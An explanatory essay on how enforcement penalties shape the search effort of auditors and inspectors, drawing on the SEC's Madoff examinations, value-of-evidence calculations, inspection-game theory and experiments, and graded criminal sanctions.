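# How enforcement penalties affect the search effort of auditors and investigators

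## What decides how hard an investigator looks?

An enforcement penalty is a consequence that an authority attaches to breaking a rule, such as a fine, a prison term, a lost licence or a product ban. Before anyone can impose it, somebody has to find the violation. Tax auditors, safety inspectors, detectives and company compliance teams do this work, as do testers who attack AI models to see how they fail. Their search effort is the time, money and skill they spend looking for evidence of a violation. It is limited, so at some point they have to stop. Most writing about penalties concerns the people who might break the rule, but penalties also affect investigators, who search partly because of what they expect to follow from a finding.

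The US Securities and Exchange Commission examined Bernard Madoff's investment business twice, in 2004 and 2005. Madoff was running a multi-billion-dollar Ponzi scheme, paying early investors with later investors' deposits. The examiners had a hedge fund manager's complaint that nobody could reproduce Madoff's returns, and they had caught Madoff in contradictions, but they had no proof. One team drafted a letter asking the National Association of Securities Dealers for independent trading data but never sent it, saying the data would take too long to review. According to *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (2009), the data would have been enough to reveal the fraud, which went on until Madoff confessed in December 2008.

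Kotz, then the SEC's inspector general, found no evidence that improper ties to Madoff had influenced the staff. Inexperience, poor planning and a narrow focus on a different offence explain much of the failure, so the case is weak evidence about the effect of penalties. It does clearly illustrate the decision about when to stop looking. Private firms with no power to demand documents saw the same warning signs and did not invest. An investor who has doubts can decline to invest, but a regulator needs enough evidence to support a case, and the examiners were far from having it. Stopping early also did harm, because Madoff cited the SEC's examinations to reassure hesitant investors.

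### The strength of evidence

The strength of evidence is the probability that a violation occurred, given everything the investigator has found so far. *Recognizing and Developing Fraud* (2023), a chapter of the staff manual of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, uses separate terms for weak and strong evidence of fraud. "First indicators", such as bank deposits far above reported income that the taxpayer cannot explain, justify more work. Only "firm indications", which are acts the taxpayer took in order to deceive, establish fraud.

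Suppose an examiner has a suspicious file. Experience suggests that 20 in every 100 such files are fraudulent, so the strength of evidence is 20%. The examiner could spend another week checking the invoices with the suppliers named on them. This check finds apparent forgeries in 80% of fraudulent files and, because of confusion or bad record-keeping, in 5% of honest ones.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new information, can then be applied by counting files. Among 100 such files, the check finds apparent forgeries in 16 of the 20 fraudulent ones and 4 of the 80 honest ones. Since 16 of the 20 files with apparent forgeries are fraudulent, finding one raises the strength of evidence to 80%. If the check finds nothing, the file is among the other 80, of which 4 are fraudulent, and the strength of evidence falls to 5%. An examiner therefore has a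 20% chance of reaching 80% and an 80% chance of dropping to 5%, which averages to the original 20%. The examiner can expect to become more certain by looking, but not more suspicious on average.

### Thresholds, steps and mistakes

What the examiner can do with 80% certainty depends on the rule that links evidence to consequences. A threshold rule imposes the full consequence once the evidence reaches a set strength, and nothing below it. Criminal trials mostly work this way. In *The Economic Case for Probability-Based Sentencing*, Siegel and Strulovici (2019) describe trials in which an acquittal brings no punishment however suspicious the record, and a conviction brings a sentence that officially ignores any remaining doubt. They also show that any reasonable rule with two verdicts convicts when the probability of guilt is above a cut-off.

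Under a graded response, the consequence rises in steps, or continuously, with the strength of the evidence. Some legal scholars want criminal sentences to work this way, and American tax penalties come fairly close. The IRS's *Return Related Penalties* (2026) sets out a penalty of 20% of the unpaid tax for negligence or a substantial understatement, and 75% for civil fraud. The IRS's *Civil Fraud* (2021) requires "clear and convincing" evidence for the fraud penalty, meaning that fraud is highly probable or reasonably certain. A criminal conviction takes proof beyond reasonable doubt. Examiners argue first for the most stringent penalty that applies and write up any others as alternatives in case it fails. The penalties also reflect the seriousness of the wrong, since negligence is a lesser wrong than fraud, but an examiner who cannot prove intent can often still impose a smaller penalty.

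Any rule that requires less than certainty produces two kinds of error, punishing the innocent and clearing the guilty. Suppose the fraud penalty applies when the evidence is at least 70% strong. After the examiner checks all 100 files, 20 taxpayers receive the penalty, 4 of them honest, and 4 fraudulent taxpayers go free. With the threshold at 85%, the examiner would punish no one, because the check can't produce evidence stronger than 80%.

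Mistaken clearances also weaken deterrence, and mistaken punishments discourage other people from lawful conduct that resembles a violation (Kaplow 2012, *On the Optimal Burden of Proof*). A shop may avoid a price promotion that could look like an attempt to drive out rivals, and a doctor may turn away high-risk patients for fear of a malpractice suit.

### When another week is worth its cost

The value of evidence is the expected gain from one more piece, which comes from the chance that the piece changes the response. Suppose a deserved fraud penalty does the public $60,000 of good and a wrongful one does $140,000 of harm. The expected good and harm are equal at a strength of 70%, since 0.7 × $60,000 and 0.3 × $140,000 both come to $42,000. The examiner should impose the penalty only above that strength.

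At 20%, the examiner would impose no penalty without a further check. With the check, 100 files yield 16 deserved penalties worth $960,000 and 4 wrongful ones that cost $560,000. The net gain is $400,000, or $4,000 a file, so the check is worth doing if a week of the examiner's time costs $2,000. The result is very different for other starting points.

| Strength before the check | If forgeries turn up | If nothing turns up | Value of the week |
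|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64%, no penalty | 2%, no penalty | $0 |
| 20% | 80%, penalty | 5%, no penalty | $4,000 |
| 70% | 97%, penalty | 33%, no penalty | $31,500 |
| 90% | 99%, penalty | 65%, no penalty | $2,500 |
| 95% | over 99%, penalty | 80%, penalty | $0 |

In the top and bottom rows, the week is worth nothing because every possible result leads to the same response. The check still yields as much information as it would anywhere else and moves the probability a good deal. The week is worth most at the threshold, where the decision is most in doubt.

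Siegel and Strulovici find the same pattern with a simpler model, in which a piece of evidence is equally likely to raise or lower the probability of guilt by a fixed amount. If both results leave the defendant on the same side of the cut-off, the evidence has no value. Doctors use this reasoning too. *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* compares two patients in Uganda with suspected tuberculosis. For one, a negative test would bring the probability of disease below the level at which doctors treat, so the test matters. The other patient's probability is so high that treatment would be the better choice even after a negative test, so the doctor should treat without testing.

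In real investigations, a piece of evidence that has no value alone can still be worth having as the start of a longer search. At a strength of 10%, a single week of checking cannot change the response. But suppose the examiner can follow a find with a second week of equally reliable, independent checks. Two finds would bring the strength to about 97%. The two-week plan is worth about $3,500 a file and costs only $2,250 on average, because most files drop out after the first week. An examiner who considers only the next week of checking will therefore close a file that was worth pursuing. IRS procedure guards against this to some extent. Once a manager and a specialist adviser agree that a file shows signs of fraud, the examiner works through a written plan until the evidence establishes fraud or the potential for it has gone. The IRS also excludes the time that such files take from its monthly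 reports to management on ageing cases. That should make it easier for examiners to be patient, which the SEC examiners evidently found too hard.

The calculation also covers only one case and leaves out the effect on people who might commit fraud later. In *Optimal Multistage Adjudication*, Kaplow considers when officials should continue or drop a case, given that the prospect of their continuing deters some violators and discourages some lawful conduct. The best rule differs in kind from the ordinary value-of-evidence calculation, since a search that wastes money in one case can be worth making as a policy if the policy deters enough other violations.

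### Can a heavier penalty replace the search?

The standard account of deterrence comes from the economist Gary Becker's essay *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974), first published in 1968. In this account, people break a rule when they expect to do better by it than by spending their time and resources on something else. The explanation requires only that offenders' benefits and costs differ from other people's, not that their motives are unusual. Authorities can discourage offenders by raising the probability of conviction or the punishment.

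A 10% chance of a $10,000 fine costs a violator $1,000 on average, and so does a 1% chance of a $100,000 fine. Catching one violator in ten takes far more police, judges and juries than catching one in a hundred, whereas a larger fine costs the state almost nothing extra to collect. Becker concludes that if violators care only about the average, the cheapest policy is to push the probability of conviction close to zero and raise the fine to match. Kaplow extends the argument to the evidence threshold. Authorities can raise the penalty and demand stronger evidence, which deters violations just as much but discourages fewer people from lawful conduct.

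Becker did not think this settled the matter. Early estimates from US state data on seven serious crimes suggested that offenders usually respond more to the likelihood of conviction than to the severity of the sentence. In Becker's framework, that pattern means offenders like risk, so an authority does better to keep a real chance of catching them. Becker also acknowledged that judges and juries might refuse to convict when the punishment seems too harsh.

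Becker's model also leaves out the examiner who decides whether a letter is worth sending, and this gap matters more for search effort. In the model, the authorities pay for a probability of conviction. The inspection game includes the examiner's decision by modelling a possible violator and an inspector who each choose based on what they expect the other to do.

The type of enforcement also affects how much a search costs and what triggers it. Kaplow distinguishes investigation, which begins with a known harm such as a murder or a polluted well, from auditing, in which officials examine acts at random. Deterrence lowers the cost of investigation because fewer harms lead to fewer inquiries. Auditing costs grow with the number of acts examined, whether or not they are harmful. Because an auditor starts without a known harm, a violation may go unnoticed if the audit stops too soon.

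### Who is looking

The calculations so far assume a disinterested official, who wants the right answer and gains nothing from either finding. Siegel and Strulovici explicitly make the same assumption, setting aside the possible biases of police, prosecutors and experts. A heavier penalty can make such an official search more or less. If it doubles both the good of a deserved penalty and the harm of a wrongful one, the threshold stays at 70% and the week of checking at a 20% starting point is worth $8,000 instead of $4,000. If it doubles only the harm, the threshold rises to about 82%. Forged invoices would then bring the file only to 80%, which is no longer enough, so the week is worth nothing. An official with no stake in the result may still care how much work the search takes, as the unsent letter about Madoff suggests.

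An interested investigator gains from a particular finding, whether guilty or clean. If the tax examiner earns a 10% commission on a $100,000 penalty, the same week of checking brings in $2,000 on average. A fifth of that comes from penalties on honest taxpayers, which earn the same commission. Doubling the penalty doubles the commission, however much it changes the harm from a mistake. An auditor who depends on the goodwill of the company under audit has the opposite incentive, because a serious finding may drive the client away.

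An organisation that conducts a self-audit, a search for its own violations, pays for what it finds. If the company in the example has to report any forged invoices and accept the $100,000 penalty, the week of checking has an expected cost of $20,000, not counting staff time. A heavier penalty makes the search even less attractive, unless the company thinks an outside examiner would find the invoices anyway and reporting them first would bring a lighter penalty.

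## Do heavier penalties make inspectors inspect less?

An outside inspector, unlike a company auditing itself, doesn't pay the penalty for violations the search finds. A heavier penalty may still make the inspector search less, because it deters violators and leaves fewer violations to find. Once potential violators notice that inspectors are searching less, the penalty loses some of its deterrent effect.

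In 1989 the political scientist George Tsebelis argued that inspectors respond to heavier penalties by inspecting less, which cancels the entire deterrent effect. He used the inspection game, with both sides choosing at the same time. His argument offered an explanation for why some field studies find that heavier punishment reduces crime and others find no effect.

### Working out the inspection game

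Suppose a violator gains 1 by breaking a rule if the inspector doesn't look. If the inspector looks, the violator gains nothing and pays a fine of 1. Each inspection costs the inspector 5, and catching a violator brings a reward of 10, for a net gain of 5.

| | Inspector looks | Inspector does not look |
|---|---|---|
| Violate | violator −1, inspector +5 | violator +1, inspector 0 |
| Comply | violator 0, inspector −5 | violator 0, inspector 0 |

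No fixed pair of choices is stable here. If the violator always violates, the inspector should always look. The violator should then stop, so the inspector should stop looking, and violating becomes worthwhile again. The only stable outcome is a mixed equilibrium, in which each side varies its choices at rates that leave the other with nothing to gain by changing.

If the inspection rate is *p* and the fine is *F*, a violator gains 1 with probability 1 − *p* and loses *F* with probability *p*, so violating yields (1 − *p*) − *pF* on average. Complying yields 0. The inspection rate that makes the two equal is *p* = 1/(1 + *F*), which is 1/2 for a fine of 1 and 1/4 for a fine of 3.

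The violation rate must likewise leave the inspector indifferent. If a share *v* of people violate, the inspector earns 10*v* − 5 per inspection on average, which is zero when *v* is 1/2. In general, the violation rate equals the cost of an inspection divided by the reward for a catch. The fine doesn't affect this rate, so raising the fine from 1 to 3 halves the inspection rate but still leaves half the people violating.

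Just after the fine goes up, fewer people violate, so inspecting is no longer worthwhile. Inspectors cut back until violating is worthwhile again, which happens at an inspection rate of 1/4. An authority that wants fewer violations should instead change the inspector's payoffs. Doubling the reward for a catch to 20 would cut the violation rate to 1/4 and, in theory, leave the inspection rate unchanged. In the inspection game, unlike in Becker's account, a heavier punishment itself lowers the probability of getting caught.

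### What people do when they play it

Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, tested these predictions on 196 people at the University of Leipzig. Participants earned money in a knowledge quiz. Half of them then became "citizens", who could steal from one another, and the other half became inspectors. In each of 30 rounds, the computer paired citizens at random and gave each one an inspector. A citizen who stole gained 5 points, and the victim lost 10. Inspectors could pay 5 points to check on their citizen and earned 10 for catching a theft. The fine was 6 points for 15 rounds and 25 for the other 15, and about half the participants started with the high fine.

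Thieves kept the 5 points even when caught, which changes the formula slightly. The equilibrium inspection rate is the gain divided by the fine, or 83% at the low fine and 20% at the high one. In equilibrium, citizens steal half the time at both fines. The observed figures below are the ranges covering the middle half of the rounds.

| | Fine of 6 | Fine of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection, equilibrium | 83% | 20% |
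| Inspection, low fine first | 48–56% | 31–40% |
| Inspection, high fine first | 54–64% | 42–56% |
| Theft, equilibrium | 50% | 50% |
| Theft, low fine first | 54–66% | 33–46% |
| Theft, high fine first | 64–72% | 44–52% |

The heavier fine made inspectors inspect less, but the effect was fairly small. In conference slides on the experiment from 2006, Rauhut estimated that inspection fell by about 15 percentage points, compared with a fall of 63 in equilibrium. Theft fell by about 21 points, although in equilibrium it should not have changed.

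Neither citizens nor inspectors earned as much as they could have. At the low fine, inspectors checked about 55% of the time, so a theft earned 1.7 points on average and a citizen who cared only about money would have stolen in every round. At the high fine, inspectors checked around 40% of the time and a theft lost 5 points on average, yet citizens still stole in more than a third of the rounds. Inspectors would have earned more by always checking at the low fine, when about 65% of citizens were stealing and each check earned 1.5 points. But those 1.5 points were worth only 3 cents, because the experimenters converted inspectors' points into money at a fifth of the citizens' rate. The small stakes may partly explain why inspectors responded so weakly.

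Rauhut and Junker attribute the results to limits on people's reasoning. They simulated players who learn from experience and added random noise to their decisions. Without noise, theft and inspection swung up and down around the equilibrium rates. With about half of each decision left to chance, the simulated rates came close to the observed ones at both fines. That is a lot of noise, and Rauhut and Junker acknowledge that the simulation results depend on the kind of noise they chose. It is still plausible that the heavier fine deterred theft because inspectors eased off more slowly than was in their interest, which left the inspection rate too high for theft to pay.

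Inspectors might inspect even less if they had more time. Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, fitted a learning model to an experiment of the same design and size and found that people learn slowly in this game. Fifteen rounds at each fine may be too few for them to adjust fully, whereas real inspectors have years to notice that a heavier penalty has made violations rarer.

In the game's equilibrium, a larger reward for catching a thief should also reduce theft without increasing inspection. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, tested this with 200 people. Theft fell, but inspection rose. People evidently respond to their opponent's payoffs, as the equilibrium requires, but also to their own.

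Much therefore depends on who receives the fine. Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2014), in *Encouraging Compliance*, ran an inspection game in which standard theory predicts that fines reduce violations and bonuses for compliance increase them. This makes sense if the inspector collects the fines and pays the bonuses. Suppose an employer can spend 15 to check whether a worker is shirking, and saves a wage of 20 if the worker is. The equilibrium shirking rate is then 15/20, or 75%. If the employer also collects a fine of 10 from a shirker, a catch is worth 30 and the shirking rate falls to 50%. If the employer instead has to pay a bonus of 10 to anyone found working, checking becomes less attractive and the shirking rate rises to 83%.

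In the experiment, fines reduced violations. Bonuses did not make people work harder, according to the university's research briefing on the study, *Bankers, beware*, and employers and workers together earned 19% more with fines than with bonuses. The gain went to the employers, since workers earned less than they did without fines.

*Discretionary Sanctions and Rewards in the Repeated Inspection Game* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2015) reports a further experiment in which employers and workers played the game repeatedly. Inspection and shirking were both predicted to occur 75% of the time. Employers inspected 70% of the time, but workers shirked only 46% of the time. At that rate of shirking, an inspection lost the employer nearly 6 points on average in that round. Employers may have accepted this loss to improve the worker's later behaviour, which the single-round game leaves out.

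The researchers then let some employers impose an additional sanction after an inspection, paying 1 point for every 3 points taken from the worker. Shirking fell to 29%, even though a selfish employer would never use the sanction. Letting employers give rewards after an inspection reduced shirking by just as much, though employers inspected more often in order to give them. When employers could reward workers without inspecting, shirking fell to 15%. These experiments support a weaker claim than Tsebelis's, that heavier penalties can reduce search effort but people do not adjust precisely enough to cancel the deterrent effect.

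### When an authority counts catches

In the inspection game, each inspector deals with one possible violator at a time. A police force or a company's compliance department watches a whole population, and its superiors often know only how many violations it has found. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* (Buechel and Muehlheusser, 2016) studies what superiors in this position can get an inspector to do. The inspector chooses a detection rate, which people have a good idea of, and each person commits a violation if the gain is larger than the detection rate times the fine.

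Suppose there are 100 people whose gains from a violation are spread evenly from 0 to 1. With a fine of 1 and a detection rate of 30%, the 70 people with gains above 0.3 violate and the inspector catches 21 of them.

| Fine | Detection rate | Violators | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 67% | 60 | 40 |
| 0.6 | 83% | 50 | 42 |
| 0.6 | 100% | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | 30% | 70 | 21 |
| 1 | 50% | 50 | 25 |
| 1 | 70% | 30 | 21 |

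The authority sees only the number of catches, in the last column. With a fine of 1, the inspector can produce 21 catches by working hard, which leaves few violators, or by working much less, which leaves many. The pay is the same, so the inspector works less. No scheme that pays for catches, however generous, can raise the search rate above the level that maximizes catches, because beyond that level more searching deters so many violations that catches fall.

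The ceiling on the inspector's effort is 1/(2 × fine), as long as the fine is at least 0.5. It falls from 0.83 at a fine of 0.6 to 0.5 at a fine of 1 and 0.25 at a fine of 2. At all three fines, half the population violates when the inspector works at the ceiling. A heavier fine reduces violations only if the original fine was very low. With a fine of 0.4, 60 people in 100 violate even if the inspector catches every violator, and raising the fine to 0.5 lowers that to 50.

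Buechel and Muehlheusser go further and state that a heavier fine can make deterrence worse, but their own examples don't support this. With evenly spread gains, and with the other distributions they try, the lowest violation rate that the authority can achieve stays the same as the fine rises. The same is true of any distribution of gains. The number of violators depends only on the expected fine, which is the detection rate times the fine. The number of catches is the number of violators times the expected fine, divided by the fine. A larger fine therefore reduces the number of catches at every expected fine in the same proportion. The expected fine that produces the most catches does not change, and neither does the number of violators at that expected fine, so the ceiling can cancel the benefit of a heavier fine but can't make deterrence worse.

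In the model, a heavier fine can increase violations if the inspector profits from them, for instance through bribes. Suppose the inspector earns 1 for each catch, each violation is worth 0.5 to the inspector, and the cost of effort is the square of the detection rate. Raising the fine from 1 to 1.5 then cuts the inspector's chosen detection rate from 12.5% to 5%, and the number of violators rises from about 88 in 100 to about 93. With the heavier fine, each bit of extra inspection deters more people who would have paid bribes, so the inspector inspects less.

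An inspector who strongly dislikes violations behaves in the opposite way. When the dislike outweighs the cost of effort, the authority can induce only high detection rates, of 50% or more at a fine of 1, because the inspector would rather produce any given number of catches by searching harder and having fewer people violate. Paying per catch, as some programmes do to attract bug hunters, then lowers the detection rate. If each violation causes the inspector distress worth 1.5, the inspector chooses a detection rate of 75% with no payment per catch. A payment of 1 per catch lowers the rate to 62.5%, and a payment of 4 lowers it to 55%, because an inspector who wants more catches has to let more people violate. If the distress is worth only 0.5, the same payments raise the rate from 25% to 37.5% and 45%.

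A heavier fine can also make the motivated inspector search more. With no payment per catch, this inspector's best detection rate is proportional to the fine, so it rises from 37.5% at a fine of 0.5 to 75% at a fine of 1. This inspector wants to deter people, and each unit of effort deters more of them when the fine is higher. The result can be too much enforcement. Buechel and Muehlheusser give the example of minor parking offences, which an overly keen inspector may stamp out at a cost greater than the harm the offences do.

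### Promising to keep looking

The inspection game has a simple solution if the inspector can commit, meaning it can fix an inspection rate in advance and keep to it even when inspecting is no longer worthwhile. In the example at the start of the section, if an authority committed to inspecting slightly more than half the time, violators would lose on average at a fine of 1, so nobody would violate. With a fine of 3, it would need to inspect only slightly more than a quarter of the time. A heavier penalty still reduces search effort, but with commitment it does so without increasing violations and cuts the authority's costs by about half, much as Becker's account suggests.

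The inspector would then spend money on inspections that never find anything, and any inspector free to reconsider would stop. Che, Kim and Mierendorff (2026), in *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment*, point out that regulators often have no formal way to commit to an inspection policy. In their model without commitment, when violations are common enough to be worth checking for, the authority loses as much as it would by inspecting all the time, however heavy the penalty.

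They argue that an authority's need for data can take the place of a promise to inspect. Suppose a tax-evasion scheme comes and goes without the authorities knowing, and people can cheat only while it is available. If inspectors catch someone, they know the scheme is in use. Each search that finds nothing lowers their estimate of the chance that it is still available. When they stop looking, that estimate drifts back towards the long-run average, because a scheme that had gone may have returned.

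An authority that considers only the present inspects when today's expected benefit covers the cost, and eases off as soon as it doesn't. In the long run this works no better than ignoring the data. The authority could use the data to judge when it can safely stop, but it learns only while inspecting, and it cuts back before its estimate falls low enough to justify stopping. A far-sighted authority keeps inspecting even when today's expected benefit is somewhat below the cost, because what it finds will improve its later decisions, as with the tax examiner's two-week plan in the previous section. Violators who know this have to hold back more before inspection stops being worthwhile, so the violation rate is lower in equilibrium.

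This works only if the authority has the data to itself. If possible violators can see the same record of detections, they know how suspicious the authority is at every moment and can adjust. The extra curiosity then has no benefit, and the far-sighted authority does no better than one that ignores its data. Inspectorates therefore have a reason to be careful about how much of their detection record they publish.

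An inspector who wants to keep looking may still fail to deter anyone. Lukyanov (2026), in *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap*, considers a firm that can't tell whether its inspector can audit regularly or is short of capacity. Silence means periods with no audit. An audit that finds nothing doesn't count as silence, because it shows that the inspector can still act.

Suppose an able inspector trying its hardest audits the firm in 50% of periods and a constrained one in 10%. At first the firm thinks there is an 80% chance that the inspector is able, so it expects a 42% chance of an audit. With a fine of 3 and audits that never miss a violation, violating pays if that chance is below 25%. Each period without an audit makes the firm think it more likely that the inspector is constrained. After three such periods it expects a 26% chance of an audit, and after four, 21%. The firm then violates,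 even though the inspector may be able and trying its hardest. Lukyanov calls this a capacity trap and proves that, under certain conditions, a long enough stretch without audits leads to it. The proof uses a fuller model in which audits can miss violations and a finding ends the relationship. The stretch may have to be very long if the firm cares a lot about the future, and a clean audit can interrupt the process.

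With a fine of 10 in the simplified example, even the constrained inspector's 10% audit rate would deter the firm, however long it went without an audit. If the fine can't go that high, the authority can instead improve its worst inspectors. Suppose it raises the constrained rate to 26% and lowers the able rate to 46%, which keeps the initial audit probability at 42%. After four periods without an audit, the firm still expects one with a probability of 37%. Reliable modest capacity deters better over a long period without audits than high capacity that may not exist.

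### What violators assume about inspection

The argument that penalties cancel out relies on violators expecting fewer inspections when the penalty goes up. Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026), in *Opening the Black Box*, asked people directly about their expectations. They put 675 participants into groups of three, in which one member could take 1,500 points intended for the German Red Cross. A second member chose the probability of detection, from 25% to 85%, and higher probabilities cost more. The sanction for a detected taker was between 100 and 1,900 points, set by the third member in some groups, by the second member in others, and at random by the computer in the rest. The possible taker knew the sanction but not the probability of detection.

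The enforcers tended to choose a higher probability of detection when somebody had deliberately chosen a higher sanction, but not when the computer had drawn it. The increase is the reverse of what happened in Leipzig, and the enforcers' incentives may explain the difference. In Leipzig, inspectors earned money from catches, which became scarcer under the heavier fine. In this experiment, the enforcers earned nothing from a catch and paid some or all of the cost of detection, so they had no selfish reason to choose more than the minimum. They resemble Buechel and Muehlheusser's motivated inspectors, who may search harder when the penalty is heavier.

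The evidence for this is limited at high sanctions because few people chose them. Only 23 groups had a deliberately chosen sanction of 1,300, and 4 had one of 1,900. Where the same person chose both the sanction and the detection rate, stricter people may have chosen higher levels of both. The groups in which a different person set the sanction are better evidence that enforcers respond to it.

As a group, possible takers didn't anticipate any of this. The researchers asked them to guess the probability of detection at every level of sanction and offered 2,000 points for a correct answer. On average, their guesses barely changed between the lowest sanction and the highest, but individuals disagreed. Only 33% expected less detection at higher sanctions, as violators do in the inspection game. About 34% expected more, and they seem to have read a severe sanction as a sign that the enforcer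 was serious. Another 20% expected no difference, and the guesses of the remaining 13% had no clear pattern.

Participants took less from the charity when the sanction was higher, as one would expect if the sanction changes but people's estimate of the risk does not. An authority could therefore raise its penalties, quietly inspect less and still deter people for a while. Each group played only once, so the experiment can't show how long that would last. The citizens in Leipzig had a chance to learn, because they found out after every round whether their inspector had checked. They continued to steal less under the heavier fine, but their inspectors had also cut back much less than the theory predicts.

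## What happens to search when the sanction rises with the strength of the evidence?

Real searches often end in doubt, although the simplest inspection game assumes that an inspector who looks always learns the truth. Under a threshold rule, a barely sufficient case brings the same sanction as an overwhelming one. Lando (2005), in *Size of the Sanction Should Depend on the Weight of the Evidence*, argued that sentences should be heavier when the evidence is stronger.

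The working-paper version with the same title, Lando (2004), illustrates the argument with a person considering a crime that could lead to either of two kinds of trial, each with a 20% chance. In one, DNA evidence makes the court 99% certain of guilt, and in the other, witness testimony makes it 90% certain. If a conviction in either trial brings three years in prison, the potential offender faces an average of 1.13 years. If the court gives five years on the DNA evidence and one year on the testimony, the average rises to 1.17 years. The state pays for the same number of prison years either way, but for every pair of trials, innocent people serve an average of 0.15 years under the unequal sentences, compared with 0.33 under the equal ones.

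Sentences that rise with the strength of the evidence deter more than uniform sentences because a sentence deters only when it falls on a guilty person, and moving prison time from weak cases to strong ones puts more of it on the guilty. The extra deterrence depends on potential offenders knowing that courts sometimes convict the innocent. If they think every convict is guilty, the two schemes deter them equally.

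Lando was less sure how graded sanctions would affect search. In the working paper, he mentions that a high threshold may push prosecutors to discover the truth, since they can't get a conviction without strong evidence, but he leaves the question for further study. In the published article, as quoted by Siegel and Strulovici, he acknowledges that graded sanctions could affect how prosecutors and defence lawyers look for evidence, but writes that it is "not obvious what the effect will be".

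Siegel and Strulovici (2015), in *On the Design of Criminal Trials*, found that for a disinterested investigator, a lighter sentence for convictions on weaker evidence makes further search more worthwhile at some strengths of evidence and less worthwhile at others. Their 2019 paper refines the analysis.

### A lighter sentence for weaker convictions

Suppose a court convicts when the evidence is at least 80% strong and always gives ten years. Siegel and Strulovici suggest an intermediate sanction of seven years when the strength is between 80% and 90%, and keeping the ten-year sentence above that. The court still convicts the same people and nobody serves longer, whereas Lando's scheme lengthens some sentences.

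The lighter sentence also benefits guilty people, but the change is still an improvement because wrongful convictions rest on fairly weak evidence more often than correct ones do. A single sentence for everyone is a compromise between punishing the guilty enough and not punishing the innocent too much. Innocent people make up a larger share of the weaker convictions, so the best compromise for that group is a shorter sentence. Siegel and Strulovici prove that such an improvement exists whenever the original sentence was the best single sentence, even if it was partly meant to deter.

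### What one more piece of evidence is worth

The numerical example uses a scale on which a sentence of 0 is an acquittal and a sentence of 1 is right for someone certainly guilty. A sentence of *s* causes a social loss of (1 − *s*)² if the defendant is guilty and *s*² if the defendant is innocent. The loss is therefore 1 when a guilty person is acquitted or an innocent person gets the full sentence, and a sentence of 1/2 causes a loss of 1/4 in either case. If the strength of the evidence is *p*, the expected loss is *p*(1 − *s*)² + (1 − *p*)*s*².

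With two verdicts, the court acquits if the strength of the evidence is below 1/3 and otherwise gives a sentence of 2/3. The threshold is so low because the formula treats acquitting the guilty and fully punishing the innocent as equally bad, which criminal courts do not. With three verdicts, the court still acquits below 1/3, but gives a sentence of 1/3 when the strength is between 1/3 and 1/2, and a sentence of 2/3 when it is 1/2 or higher.

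When the strength of the evidence is 40%, the two-verdict court imposes a sentence of 2/3, and the expected loss is 0.4 × 1/9 + 0.6 × 4/9 ≈ 0.311. The three-verdict court imposes a sentence of 1/3, and the expected loss is 0.4 × 4/9 + 0.6 × 1/9 ≈ 0.244.

| Strength of evidence | Expected loss, two verdicts | Expected loss, three verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 30% | 0.300 | 0.300 |
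| 40% | 0.311 | 0.244 |
| 50% | 0.278 | 0.278 |
| 60% | 0.244 | 0.244 |

Suppose that one more piece of evidence works as in Siegel and Strulovici's simple model from the first section and moves the strength of the evidence up or down by 10 percentage points. The value of the new piece is the average amount by which it reduces the expected loss.

When the strength of the evidence is 30%, the loss under two verdicts is 0.300. The new evidence moves the strength to 20% or 40%, where the losses are 0.200 and 0.311, for an average of 0.256. The new evidence is therefore worth 0.044, the amount by which it reduces the average loss. Under three verdicts, the loss at 40% is only 0.244, so the average falls to 0.222 and the same evidence is worth 0.078. The other values are calculated the same way.

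| Strength before the search | Value, two verdicts | Value, three verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.044 | 0.078 |
| 40% | 0.022 | −0.044 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.033 |
| 60% | 0 | 0 |

If the evidence costs 0.02 to collect, an investigator under two verdicts should look for it when the probability of guilt is 30% or 40%. With a third verdict that carries a lighter sentence, the investigator should look at 30% and 50% but not at 40%, a gap that Siegel and Strulovici call a "doughnut hole". Just above the old threshold, the lighter sentence already suits the doubtful evidence, so resolving the doubt has less benefit.

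The value at 40% is negative, so gathering the evidence would raise the expected loss even if it took no effort. If the strength falls to 30%, the court has to acquit, for an expected loss of 0.300. A sentence of 1/3 would cause a loss of only 0.211, but the court can't give it because the old threshold for conviction still applies. The tax examiner in the first section never faced this problem, because searching can't leave an official worse off, apart from the effort it takes, if the official can choose the best response after each result.

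One number in the example is slightly off. Under this loss formula, the best sentence for a group of defendants equals the share of them who are guilty. Defendants whose probability of guilt is between 1/3 and 1/2 have an average probability above 1/3, so the best light sentence for them is also somewhat above 1/3. A light sentence of 0.4 would move the upper step from 50% to about 53%. The value of evidence would still be negative at 40%, at about −0.04, and positive around the upper step.

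The example also shows that the effect on total search depends on the mix of cases. The 2015 paper says that a third verdict generally increases the value of evidence. That is too strong, because an office whose cases are mostly at 40% would search less after the change. The 2019 paper more carefully claims an increase only in some regions.

### A sanction proportional to the evidence

Siegel and Strulovici also show that, however many verdicts there are, adding another can always improve on them. Their argument for one intermediate sentence therefore extends to many, and in the limit to a sanction that rises continuously with the strength of the evidence. Under their loss formula, the best sentence, as a fraction of the full sentence, equals the strength of the evidence, so a defendant with 30% evidence gets 30% of the full sentence.

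The expected loss then simplifies to *p*(1 − *p*). At a strength of 40%, the loss is 0.24. One more piece of evidence changes the loss to 0.25 or 0.21, which average 0.23, so the evidence is worth 0.01. At 50%, the loss is 0.25 now and 0.24 after either result, so the evidence is again worth 0.01, as it is at every other starting point.

Under a proportional sanction, each piece of evidence changes the sentence by only a tenth of the full sentence, and a slightly wrong sentence does little harm. The investigator therefore has a weak incentive to search at every level of evidence, whereas under two verdicts the incentive is strong near the threshold. In the example, the incentive under two verdicts is up to about seven times as strong, with the largest difference when the investigator starts exactly at the threshold.

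At a cost of 0.02, the investigator would never look, but at 0.005 the investigator would always look, however weak or strong the evidence.

### Cheap and expensive evidence

These values are for a single piece of evidence. Siegel and Strulovici also model an investigator who collects evidence continuously at a steady cost and can stop at any time. In that model, a third verdict makes it worthwhile to keep searching at more extreme strengths of evidence, where an investigator under two verdicts would have stopped.

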